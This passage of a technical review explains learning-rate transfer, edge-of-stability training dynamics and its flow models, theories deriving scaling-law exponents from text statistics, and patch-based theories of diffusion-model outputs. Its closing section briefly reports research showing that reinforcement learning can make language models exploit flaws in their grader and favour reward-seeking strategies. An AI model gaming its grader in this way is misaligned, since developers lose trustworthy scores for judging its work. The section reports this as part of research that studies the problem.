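Sakai and Imaizumi also found a case in which the best learning rate converges but transfer has no advantage. When the data vary equally in all the directions they span, the loss converges so quickly that the extra loss from transferring the learning rate never becomes small by comparison.

### A correct prediction from false assumptions

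A derivation shows only that its assumptions are sufficient for its conclusion, so the conclusion can still hold when they fail. μP's prediction did hold in many experiments, and it was risky because the usual practice at the time was to use the same learning rate for every layer. Its central aim, to make each layer's representations change at the same pace at every width, has also held up. Kosson and colleagues keep this aim but criticize how μP derives its rules from it.

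Successful learning-rate transfer does not confirm the theory's explanation for it. The explanation depends on full alignment, which researchers can measure and which does not hold for most of training in large language models. This matters in practice because people also use the theory to make choices in untested cases. Someone who trusted the alignment argument would choose standard weight decay and get worse transfer, and would have no reason to expect that batch size affects which kind of weight decay works.

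Training with batches much smaller than the width would be a more decisive test. Updates should then stay aligned for longer, and if Kosson and colleagues are right about the cause, standard weight decay should transfer better than it does in today's language models. If it doesn't, their account is also incomplete.

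## Curvature at the edge of stability

The similar sharpness that Noci and colleagues measured in wide and narrow networks may simply reflect the learning rate. In full-batch gradient descent, sharpness settles at $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula is much older than deep learning, but it came with a wrong prediction about what happens when training reaches that level.

### Deriving the threshold

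Take a loss with a single weight $x$ and constant curvature $s$, $L(x)=\tfrac12 s x^2$. Its slope is $sx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta s x_t=(1-\eta s)\,x_t .$$

The minimum is at zero, so $x$ is the error, and each step multiplies it by $1-\eta s$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $s<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ the threshold is 20. Starting from an error of 1:

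| Curvature $s$ | Factor per step | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

In all three cases, each step jumps over the minimum to the other side. At $s=19$ it lands a little closer to the minimum than before, and at $s=21$ a little further away.

The curvature of a network's loss differs between directions in weight space. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness* $S$, and its eigenvector is the first direction to become unstable.

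Classical theory guarantees that if the curvature stays below $S$, a step lowers the loss by at least $\eta(1-\eta S/2)\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, which is positive only when $S<2/\eta$. The natural explanation for successful training was therefore that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ throughout.

### What happens in real networks

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness rose for much of the early part of full-batch training, a rise they called *progressive sharpening*. When it passed $2/\eta$, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts. The sharpness then hovered around $2/\eta$, and the loss kept falling over the long run, although it often rose for a few steps. Training did not diverge, stall, or jump to a flatter region and stay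 there. The pattern recurred across architectures, data sets and learning rates.

In their most telling experiment, they lowered the learning rate partway through a run. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. Halving $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.005, for example, moves the threshold from 200 to 400. So the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down near $2/\eta$.

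The classical threshold is right because a quadratic approximates the loss well over short distances. But the curvature of a real loss, unlike that of a quadratic, changes as the oscillations carry the weights further out, so the prediction of divergence is wrong.

Other groups had reported similar oscillations from 2018 onwards, and in 2021 nobody could explain why training survived them.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

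Damian, Nichani and Lee supplied an explanation in 2023, which they called *self-stabilization*. It needs one more term of the Taylor expansion than optimization theory normally uses. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give a short version. Picture the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley. They are at a distance $x$ from a point $\bar w$ in the middle, along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient there is

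$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The term $xS\,u$ sends the weights back across the valley. It changes sign with $x$ at every step, so it cancels over time. The term $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$, which comes from the third derivatives of the loss, has the same sign on both walls, so its effect accumulates. Since $\nabla S$ points towards higher sharpness and gradient descent subtracts this term, oscillating lowers the sharpness.

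When the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the oscillations grow until they push it back below $2/\eta$. The oscillations then die down, and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again. The downward push depends on $x^2$, so it is negligible at first but strengthens quickly, which is why the measured sharpness drops so abruptly.

The loop also explains the average value of the sharpness $S$. Damian and co-authors found that each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by about $\eta S-1$, so the oscillation grows when $S>2/\eta$ and shrinks when $S<2/\eta$. If it returns to its starting size after a full cycle, the growth and decay have cancelled out, so the sharpness must have averaged about $2/\eta$.

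Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that several well-understood models also converge from regions where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, but their sharpness often ends well below that threshold. They constructed a simple function on which the sharpness ends just below $2/\eta$, and analyzed it rigorously.

### Central flows

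Predicting the individual oscillations is hard, because once several directions are unstable they interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues set out to predict only the average path. Averaging the gradient over the oscillations removes the term that changes sign and leaves a differential equation, the *central flow*:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{-2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}.$$

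Here $w$ is the average position and $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. Below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the threshold, the formula gives the one value of $\sigma^2$ at which the oscillations exactly cancel progressive sharpening. In effect, the flow goes downhill without the part of its motion that would increase the sharpness. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$.

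The flow keeps the curvature from rising above $2/\eta$ by construction, so that level doesn't count as a prediction. Its new predictions are the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the average loss. The oscillations should raise the training loss above the loss along the flow by $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average. The loss along the flow never rises, so a jagged training curve should be a steadily falling curve plus the extra loss from the oscillations.

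Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested these predictions on six architectures. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer were trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, and a transformer and two other sequence models were trained to sort. The researchers ran the optimizer and the central flow side by side from the same weights, with no fitted constants. In one vision transformer with $\eta=0.01$, the sharpness reached $2/\eta=200$ at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the optimizer's weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted away. Later in that run, three directions were unstable. The oscillations along them looked erratic, but the central flow correctly predicted their average size in each direction.

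That last result is the best evidence for the mechanism because it tests an intermediate quantity that nobody set by hand. A rival correction to gradient flow, proposed in 2021, penalizes large gradients instead of high sharpness. It helped slightly before the threshold and failed after it.

The agreement got worse as the learning rate increased, and at very high rates real training sometimes diverged while the flow did not. ReLU units, whose kinks violate the smoothness that a Taylor expansion needs, also made it worse. So did large spikes and strong higher-order terms, both of which were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

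The flow also takes far more computation than training the network, because it requires the sharpest directions and third derivatives of the actual loss all along the path.

### What the flows predict for adaptive optimizers

RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Researchers had long wondered what these step sizes adapt to. Cohen, Damian and colleagues first studied a version with one step size for the whole network. In this version, oscillations enlarge the gradients, larger gradients shrink the steps, and smaller steps damp the oscillations. As a result, the step size averages $2/S$, the largest stable value at the current weights, even though the optimizer never computes curvature.

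At the edge of stability, the learning rate that the user chooses therefore controls the strength of the push towards lower sharpness, rather than directly setting the size of the steps. A higher learning rate should often slow progress at first and speed it up later, once the weights have reached flatter regions that allow larger steps. The simulations showed this effect. When the team removed the sharpness penalty from the flow but kept the rule for step sizes, the flow moved into sharper regions and eventually fell behind the original.

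Full RMSProp has a separate step size for every weight. Its central flow also tracked real runs, though somewhat less accurately than the flow for gradient descent. The analysis implies that these step sizes are not the best available, and that a modified rule derived from the same equations would reduce the loss faster at the weights RMSProp visits. These are the most original predictions in this line of work because they concern the purpose of a familiar setting rather than a curve people had already seen.

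### Rod flow, edge flow and the onset

When a real training run first reaches the threshold, the sharpness overshoots $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around it with shrinking amplitude, often with a spike in the loss. The central flow misses this, because its sharpness stops at $2/\eta$. Two alternatives published in 2026 give the oscillation its own equation of motion, so the threshold follows from the dynamics.

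In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follow its midpoint, length and direction. Rod flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network and a two-layer transformer. But they started both flows only after the turbulent onset had passed.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, showed that this choice mattered. Started earlier, rod flow let the sharpness climb past the threshold just as gradient flow does. Its equation for the rod's length responds to the whole gradient, which before the onset consists mostly of ordinary downhill slope. Crossing $2/\eta$ therefore doesn't set off exponential growth. Marion's own model makes the growth explicit:

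$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\left(S-\frac{2}{\eta}\right)x .$$

The oscillation has to grow from almost nothing, and its delayed response causes the overshoot. Edge flow reproduced the overshoot and the swings in convolutional, residual and vision-transformer networks with both common losses. The networks had at most 661,000 parameters and were trained on 1,000 images. Marion also ran the central flow in only one of the six main experiments, where the two flows were about equally accurate over the whole run.

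Edge flow also suggests ways to prevent loss spikes. In simulations of a small network, either starting with larger oscillations or taking finer steps for the midpoint reduced both the overshoot and the spike. At $\eta=0.4$, gradient descent diverged while the simulation with finer steps stayed stable. Marion proposes adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large training runs, but has not tested it there.

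*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) later corrected rod flow and explained how it relates to the central flow. Training at the edge has three time scales: the weights switch sides at every step, the feedback loop takes many steps per cycle, and the midpoint drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages out only the switching, whereas the central flow averages out the cycles too. In a run with two unstable directions, averaging the rod over 250 steps nearly reproduced the central flow's covariances. The central flow therefore misses the overshoot because it averages out the cycles, which doesn't imply that its mechanism is wrong.

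They compared five flows on three networks with 31,000 to 157,000 parameters, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. This time they started before the onset. All five flows stayed more than ten times closer to the real weights than gradient flow did. Corrected rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best on the fully connected and convolutional networks. On the vision transformer, the five flows' errors were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow's error was slightly smaller than the rest. In a longer run, the errors grew about tenfold when a second direction became unstable and doubled again when a third did.

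Rod flow unexpectedly needed an artificial minimum on the size of its oscillation. Before the onset, the flow's oscillation decays towards zero, but in a real run rounding errors of about $10^{-8}$ keep the oscillation from vanishing. Without the minimum, rod flow stabilized too late. The precision of the computer's arithmetic therefore partly determines when a run reacts to the threshold.

Regis and Chewi also derived flows for momentum and Adam. Momentum with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the threshold by $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, so the usual $\beta=0.9$ raises it from $2/\eta$ to $38/\eta$. For Adam, the same threshold applies to the sharpness after rescaling by its step sizes. In all three networks, the rescaled sharpness settled within a few percent of this threshold.

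### Stochastic training and the rise in sharpness

All these tests used the full batch and small networks. Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect the flows to hold at larger scales, because the edge of stability looks much the same on ImageNet and in translation, but checking this would take too much computation. Training on random batches pushes the sharpness down more strongly than full-batch training does, but it is harder to analyze because, with the randomness, there may be no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around. Large language models are trained on random batches, so $2/\eta$ is not yet a reliable prediction of their sharpness.

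The flows also treat the loss as a given function, so they don't show how lower sharpness affects what a network learns. They don't explain why the sharpness rises, either. Progressive sharpening occurs in some simplified regression models that theorists can analyze, but nobody has derived its rate for deep networks from the architecture and the data. The formula gives the level at which the sharpness of a full-batch run will stop rising, but not whether the run will reach that level or how many steps it will take.

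## Deriving the exponents of scaling laws from data

Theories of curvature take the loss as given and don't predict how low it will go. A *scaling law* describes how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters, data or computing power. For a language model trained on $D$ tokens, and large enough that its size isn't the bottleneck, the usual form is

$$L(D)=L_\infty+B\,D^{-\alpha}.$$

There is a floor $L_\infty$ because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest is the *reducible loss*. Halving it takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, so small differences in $\alpha$ matter a great deal:

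| Exponent $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 140 times as much |
| 0.185 | about 42 times |
| 0.28 | about 12 times |
| 1/3 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times |

Laboratories routinely extrapolate from curves fitted to small runs, as Marin did. The small runs have to be as well tuned as the large one, so the recipe in Marin's *About Delphi* adjusts the learning rate for model size and training length, using rules much like those for hyperparameter transfer. Noise can also easily distort an exponent fitted to a few runs. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), a different random initialization can change a language model's loss by up to 4%.

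Deriving an exponent means calculating $\alpha$ from properties of the data or the network instead of fitting it to a loss curve.

### Geometry and frequency

The best-known early derivation is geometric. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan assumed that real data lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. A network with $N$ parameters divides this surface into a number of regions proportional to $N$ and fits a nearly linear function on each. If the surface has $d$ dimensions, the regions have a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. The error of a linear fit grows with the square of the width, and the loss with the square of the error, so

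$$L-L_\infty\propto N^{-4/d}.$$

A similar argument works for data, because the gaps between $D$ examples shrink as $D^{-1/d}$. An exponent of 0.28 would then imply about 14 dimensions. Yasaman Bahri and four co-authors, including Sharma and Kaplan, later connected such exponents to the eigenvalues of kernels. They also described a "variance-limited" case in which the loss falls as $1/D$ regardless of the data, because only ordinary sampling error remains.

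These theories have been hard to check on language. Text is a string of discrete symbols with no obvious surface, so researchers have to estimate the dimension $d$ from the internal representations of a network they have already trained. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) describes such high-level theories as difficult to test directly in large language models.

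Other theories assume that a task consists of many separate skills, the $k$-th most common of which comes up with frequency $k^{-(1+a)}$. A model that has learned the $m$ most common skills still fails on the others, whose frequencies add up to about $m^{-a}$, so the loss also follows a power law in $m$. Word frequencies follow a power law known as Zipf's law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) uses this law to derive how loss falls with width and compares the result with two real collections of text. But a bigram model predicts each token from only the previous one, while language models use much longer contexts.

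### Two statistics of text

The most complete derivation for language is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026). Cagnetta and colleagues say that no earlier theory could predict the exponent of any modern language model on any natural text. Their theory needs two measurements to do so.

The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, one compares how often they occur $k$ places apart with how often they would by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting table, $\lVert C(k)\rVert$, measures the strongest correlation at that distance. The second is how much a longer context helps. Let $H_k$ be the *conditional entropy* of the next token, which is the average loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the last $k$ tokens. Both follow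 approximate power laws:

$$\lVert C(k)\rVert\propto k^{-\beta},\qquad H_k-H_\infty\propto k^{-\gamma}.$$

In a text of $D$ tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about $1/\sqrt D$. A model can't distinguish a real correlation from chance until $k^{-\beta}$ is larger than that. This limits how far back it can usefully look, to a distance $k^*$ that grows with the data. Whatever a perfect predictor could still gain from tokens beyond $k^*$ is the reducible loss:

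$$k^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)},\qquad L(D)-H_\infty\propto (k^*)^{-\gamma}\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, $\beta$ is 0.88 and $\gamma$ is 0.325. Doubling the usable context therefore takes $2^{1.76}\approx3.4$ times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by about 20%.

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within reach well. If not, this slower learning determines the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption on contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the remaining error fell faster than the predicted rate. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would fit with the kernel's slower improvement with data on images.

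### Predicted and observed exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on TinyStories and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They varied the amount of text and tuned the settings separately for each amount. The predictions below include standard errors. The observed ranges are 95% confidence intervals from fits to the first five, eight or twelve points of the curve.

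| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Observed, 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Observed, 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | not available |

The match is good, and the theory correctly predicts that WikiText has the smaller exponent. The predictions use no constants fitted to the learning curves. The inputs to the WikiText prediction are rough, though. The estimate of $\gamma$ comes from only three points, because longer contexts had not converged. The correlations also decay at a different rate beyond 32 tokens, and the fit excludes that range.

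In a second test, the team compared the loss curves for different context lengths $k$. If the mechanism is right, dividing the amount of data by $k^{2\beta}$ and multiplying the loss by $k^{\gamma}$ should make the curves coincide. They did line up, and the match got visibly worse when the team moved $\beta$ outside its measured range. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a single slope, which many theories could predict.

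LLaMA-style transformers, which the team trained only on TinyStories, were a partial exception. Their overall loss was compatible with the predicted exponent of 0.185, but their curves lined up best with $\beta\approx0.65$ instead of the 0.88 used in that prediction. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give an exponent of 0.25. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The theory's prediction of the exponent also depends partly on a trained model. Counting gives $\beta$, but there are far too many possible contexts to count for $\gamma$, so the team estimated it from the losses of the model they had trained on the most text. The value hardly depended on the architecture, and it agreed with the value from a method that looks up matching passages in the text and trains no network. Using that method instead could in principle make the prediction independent of training.

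### The missing floor

Liu and colleagues object that this analysis ignores the irreducible loss. The formula has a floor, $H_\infty$, but the fits to the data leave it out. This matters because, if the reducible part $R$ falls as $D^{-\alpha}$ above a floor $E$, the total loss falls more slowly. On a plot with logarithmic scales, its slope is

$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln D}=-\alpha\,\frac{R}{E+R}.$$

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that fitted exponents can come out at less than half their true value if the fit omits the loss floor, which is the loss that remains however much data is used. When the floor makes up half of the loss, a true exponent of 1/3 looks like 0.17. Omitting the floor would also make the fitted exponent shrink as the data grow, and the exponent observed on TinyStories falls from about 0.19 to 0.16.

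The omission does less damage to the match itself. According to the theory, the loss at $D$ tokens is roughly the entropy at context length $k^*$, so the same floor flattens both curves. If the fits cover corresponding ranges, the measured $\gamma$ and the measured exponent should be too small by about the same factor, and the relation $\gamma/(2\beta)$ could still hold. But 0.185 and 0.141 would be slopes of the total loss over the range tested, so they would be the wrong numbers for calculating how much data halves the reducible loss.

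### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the data don't contain one. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. Correlations in such walks decay exponentially, but the loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. Counting how often each step occurs would give a data exponent of 1.

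The next step in a random walk depends only on the current node, so a longer context can't improve predictions and the mechanism of Cagnetta and colleagues doesn't apply. The experiment shows that power laws can arise without that mechanism, though it doesn't refute the mechanism for language.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text, then on text generated by progressively simpler language models, and finally on text from a bigram model, which lacks the long-range structure of language. The exponent for model size changed steadily, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. If the usable context determined the data exponent, removing long-range structure should have changed it. However, the training conditions differed between the two teams, since Barkeshli and colleagues trained on each token once, whereas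 Cagnetta and colleagues made at least eight passes over a limited text.

### Is the exponent always one third?

Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT argue that the exponents don't depend on the details of the data. In 2025, Liu and two co-authors attributed the exponent for model size to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so features interfere and leave an error of about $1/m$. This explanation concerns width, so it doesn't compete directly with a theory of data.

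Their account of training time does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, start from *softmax*, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To make a confident prediction, the network has to make its scores large. Suppose that it already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase a common scale $s$. Most of the remaining error then comes from near-ties, cases in which the top two scores differ by less than about $1/s$ of their typical size. In varied data the share of such cases is proportional to $1/s$, and so is the loss. Gradient flow gives

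$$L\propto\frac1s,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}\propto-\frac{dL}{ds}\propto\frac1{s^2},\qquad s\propto t^{1/3},\qquad L\propto t^{-1/3}.$$

If a model sees each token once, at a constant batch size and learning rate, training time is proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports fitted exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 for four models from the open Pythia family. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the original analysis gave 0.28 and a later reanalysis gave 0.37. Both are near 1/3, but the prediction is not very demanding if any value from 0.28 to 0.37 counts as agreement. Halving the reducible loss takes almost twice as large an increase in data with an exponent of 0.28 as with 0.37.

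The growth of the scores is a better test. The first paper studied the softmax at a model's output, but in September 2026 Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore found that Pythia's output scores did not grow as predicted late in training. The scores inside some attention heads, which use softmax to choose which earlier tokens to draw on, did grow at close to the predicted rate. The researchers then trained a small model in a way that bypassed the output softmax, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3. This supports the general mechanism, but it also means that the exponent had seemed to agree with the data even though the theory described the wrong part of the network.

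Liu and Gore combine these results into a proposal that data and architecture change a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponents. When model size and data grow together in the best proportion, the reducible loss should be proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. They cite the optimizer Muon as consistent with this, because it appears to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* gives mixed support. It reports that a scaling law from one model family, plus a single model from another, is sometimes enough to forecast the second family's loss accurately, but also that families differ in how their loss depends on model size. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a case that goes against fixed exponents, in which convolutional networks learn an artificial language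 better than transformers do from the same data.

Both theories of the data exponent could be right under different conditions. Liu and Gore say that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early part of language-model training, when predictions are still vague and softmax is nearly linear, and that the later part is steeper. To tell the theories apart, one could train the same model separately on several texts with very different $\beta$ and $\gamma$, making one pass through each, and fit the floor each time. The exponent should change from text to text under Cagnetta and colleagues' theory but stay the same under Liu and Gore's.

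No independent group seems to have repeated Cagnetta and colleagues' test. The GPT-2-style models had at most 600 million parameters, and their usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.88, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000, the length of a modern context window, would take about 1.6 million times as much text.

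## Predicting what a trained model outputs or does

A scaling law can predict a language model's loss but not what the model will write, because two models with the same loss can answer the same question differently. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict outputs or behaviour directly. Their most exact predictions are for small image generators. More recently, researchers have studied which behaviours a language model learns when a grader scores its attempts during training.

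### Why a perfect image generator would only make copies

A *diffusion model* makes an image by removing noise in small steps. People train its network to recover a set of images from noisy copies, in which the added random noise ranges from a trace to enough to hide the image completely. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves a little way towards that estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

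Training penalizes the squared error of the estimate. The best possible estimate is therefore the average of all the clean images that could be behind the noise, weighted by their probability. Since the training set is finite, the only candidates are the training images $x_i$. For a noisy image $z$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate is

$$\hat x(z)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

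where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose there are two training images, and their squared distances from $z$ differ by 1. The nearer one gets 62% of the weight when $\sigma^2$ is 1 and 99.3% when it is 0.1. Each step towards the nearer image also increases that image's weight at the next step. By the end, one training image has all the weight, and the process has reproduced it exactly.

Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training images, but they also produce images unlike any of them. They produce new images only because the networks don't reach their training optimum, so a theory of what they generate has to explain how they fall short of it.

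### Building images from patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives a diffusion model's new images from two limitations of its convolutional network. The first is *locality*, which means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it, because the filters are small. The second is *translation symmetry*, which means that the network treats identical patches the same way wherever they are, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

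They then calculated the best estimate that a network with both limitations could make. It is again a weighted average, but now over patches. For the pixel at position $u$,

$$\hat x_u(z)=\sum_q w_q\,q_0,\qquad w_q\propto e^{-\lVert z_u-q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z_u$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $q$ runs over every patch of the same size in the training images, and $q_0$ is the central pixel of $q$. (Kamb and Ganguli's version also shrinks the images as it adds noise, which rescales the formula without changing its structure.) Each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant parts of an image can move towards different training images, and the result is a mosaic of training patches.

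With translation symmetry alone, the formula produces only shifted copies of training images. Locality lets it combine patches from different images, but without translation symmetry each patch has to stay in its original position. Even with both limitations, position still matters near image borders, because networks usually surround an image with zeros. Zeros in a patch show where it is, so the formula matches edge patches only with edge patches and corner patches only with corner patches.

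Kamb and Ganguli also proved that if the process settles down, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With patches of three by three pixels, an image is a possible result if every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. For example, an image with stripes two pixels wide is possible, but one with stripes one pixel wide is not. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

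### Comparing theory and network image by image

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network. In the first, a small residual network, a pixel could depend on an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels. The second, a *UNet*, processes an image at several resolutions, so a pixel can depend on the whole image. The data were MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA (celebrity faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels).

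They gave the formula and each network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. "Copying" is the formula that reproduces training images.

| Data | Residual network: patches | Residual network: copying | UNet: patches | UNet: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
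| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

This match is much more detailed than agreement on an average, because the theory predicts all 3,072 pixel values of a colour image of this size for each sample of noise. The UNet's 0.93 on Fashion-MNIST is less impressive than its 0.95 on CIFAR-10, because copying alone reaches 0.80 on Fashion-MNIST.

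The theory also reproduced a well-known defect of image generators, which often draw the wrong number of fingers or limbs. The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST produced trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same trousers from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

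In another test, Kamb and Ganguli changed the networks to treat opposite edges of the image as joined, which removes the information borders give about position. The theory predicts that digits will then lose some of their shape and look more like texture, and they did. The match for the residual network stayed at 0.94 on CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.77 on MNIST, where copying reached only 0.15.

Three things weaken the result as a prediction made in advance:

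- **Patch size.** The theory doesn't give the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli chose a size for each step of the process by comparing the formula with the trained network on a validation set. The sizes shrink from large to three by three pixels. A few fitted sizes could not produce the details of 100 images, but someone without the trained network would not know them.
- **Choice of formula.** On CelebA, the formula with locality alone matched the UNet better than the main one did, at 0.90 instead of 0.85. Faces have eyes and mouths in similar places, and a UNet can work out a pixel's position from the distant borders. The explanation is sensible, but it came after the result.
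- **Number of steps.** The networks took 150 steps to generate an image and the formula took 20. When both took 20, the match was usually worse, and for the UNet on CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

### Attention, and the source of locality

Many image generators also contain attention layers, which let each part of an image draw on any other part. This violates the theory's assumption of locality, so the theory should do worse on these models. For a UNet with attention that someone else had trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from their residual network, so they fitted nothing to the UNet.

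The median summarizes quite different cases. Some of the network's images were incoherent and closely matched the patch mosaic. Others showed a recognizable object and looked little like the mosaic. In the largest group, the network seemed to have turned part of the mosaic into an object, with a smoother background behind it. The theory does not explain how attention does this, which matters because people want recognizable objects from an image generator.

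Locality may still be more general than the derivation suggests. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the best possible estimate. Two of the networks were transformers, which have no built-in restriction to small patches. All four were close to the best estimate at low and high noise and departed from it in similar ways at intermediate noise.

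They then measured how strongly one output pixel depended on each input pixel, mainly in a network called DDPM++. At a very low noise level, a 3-by-3 pixel patch accounted for half the total sensitivity. At a noise level a thousand times higher, that share took a 13-by-13 pixel patch.

Niedoba and colleagues suggest that networks work from local patches because this is nearly optimal on most training inputs. When there is little noise, even a small patch is enough to identify the original image. When there is a lot of noise, every training image is about equally likely, whether judged from a patch or the whole image. Local estimates are inaccurate mainly at intermediate noise levels, where the networks are inaccurate too. If this is right, convolution isn't the only reason networks work locally.

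Their own method estimates each patch separately from the training set and averages the estimates where patches overlap. It needs no training, and its estimates were closer to the networks' than the best possible estimate was. The images it generated shared structure with the networks' images, a looser kind of agreement than Kamb and Ganguli found for purely convolutional networks. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) expresses both methods, and a third by Lukoianov and colleagues, in one mathematical framework.

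### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use RL to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. It can also make other traits more common, such as exploiting flaws in the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to use numbers to settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They report verifying the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied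 training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (types of task together with their graders).

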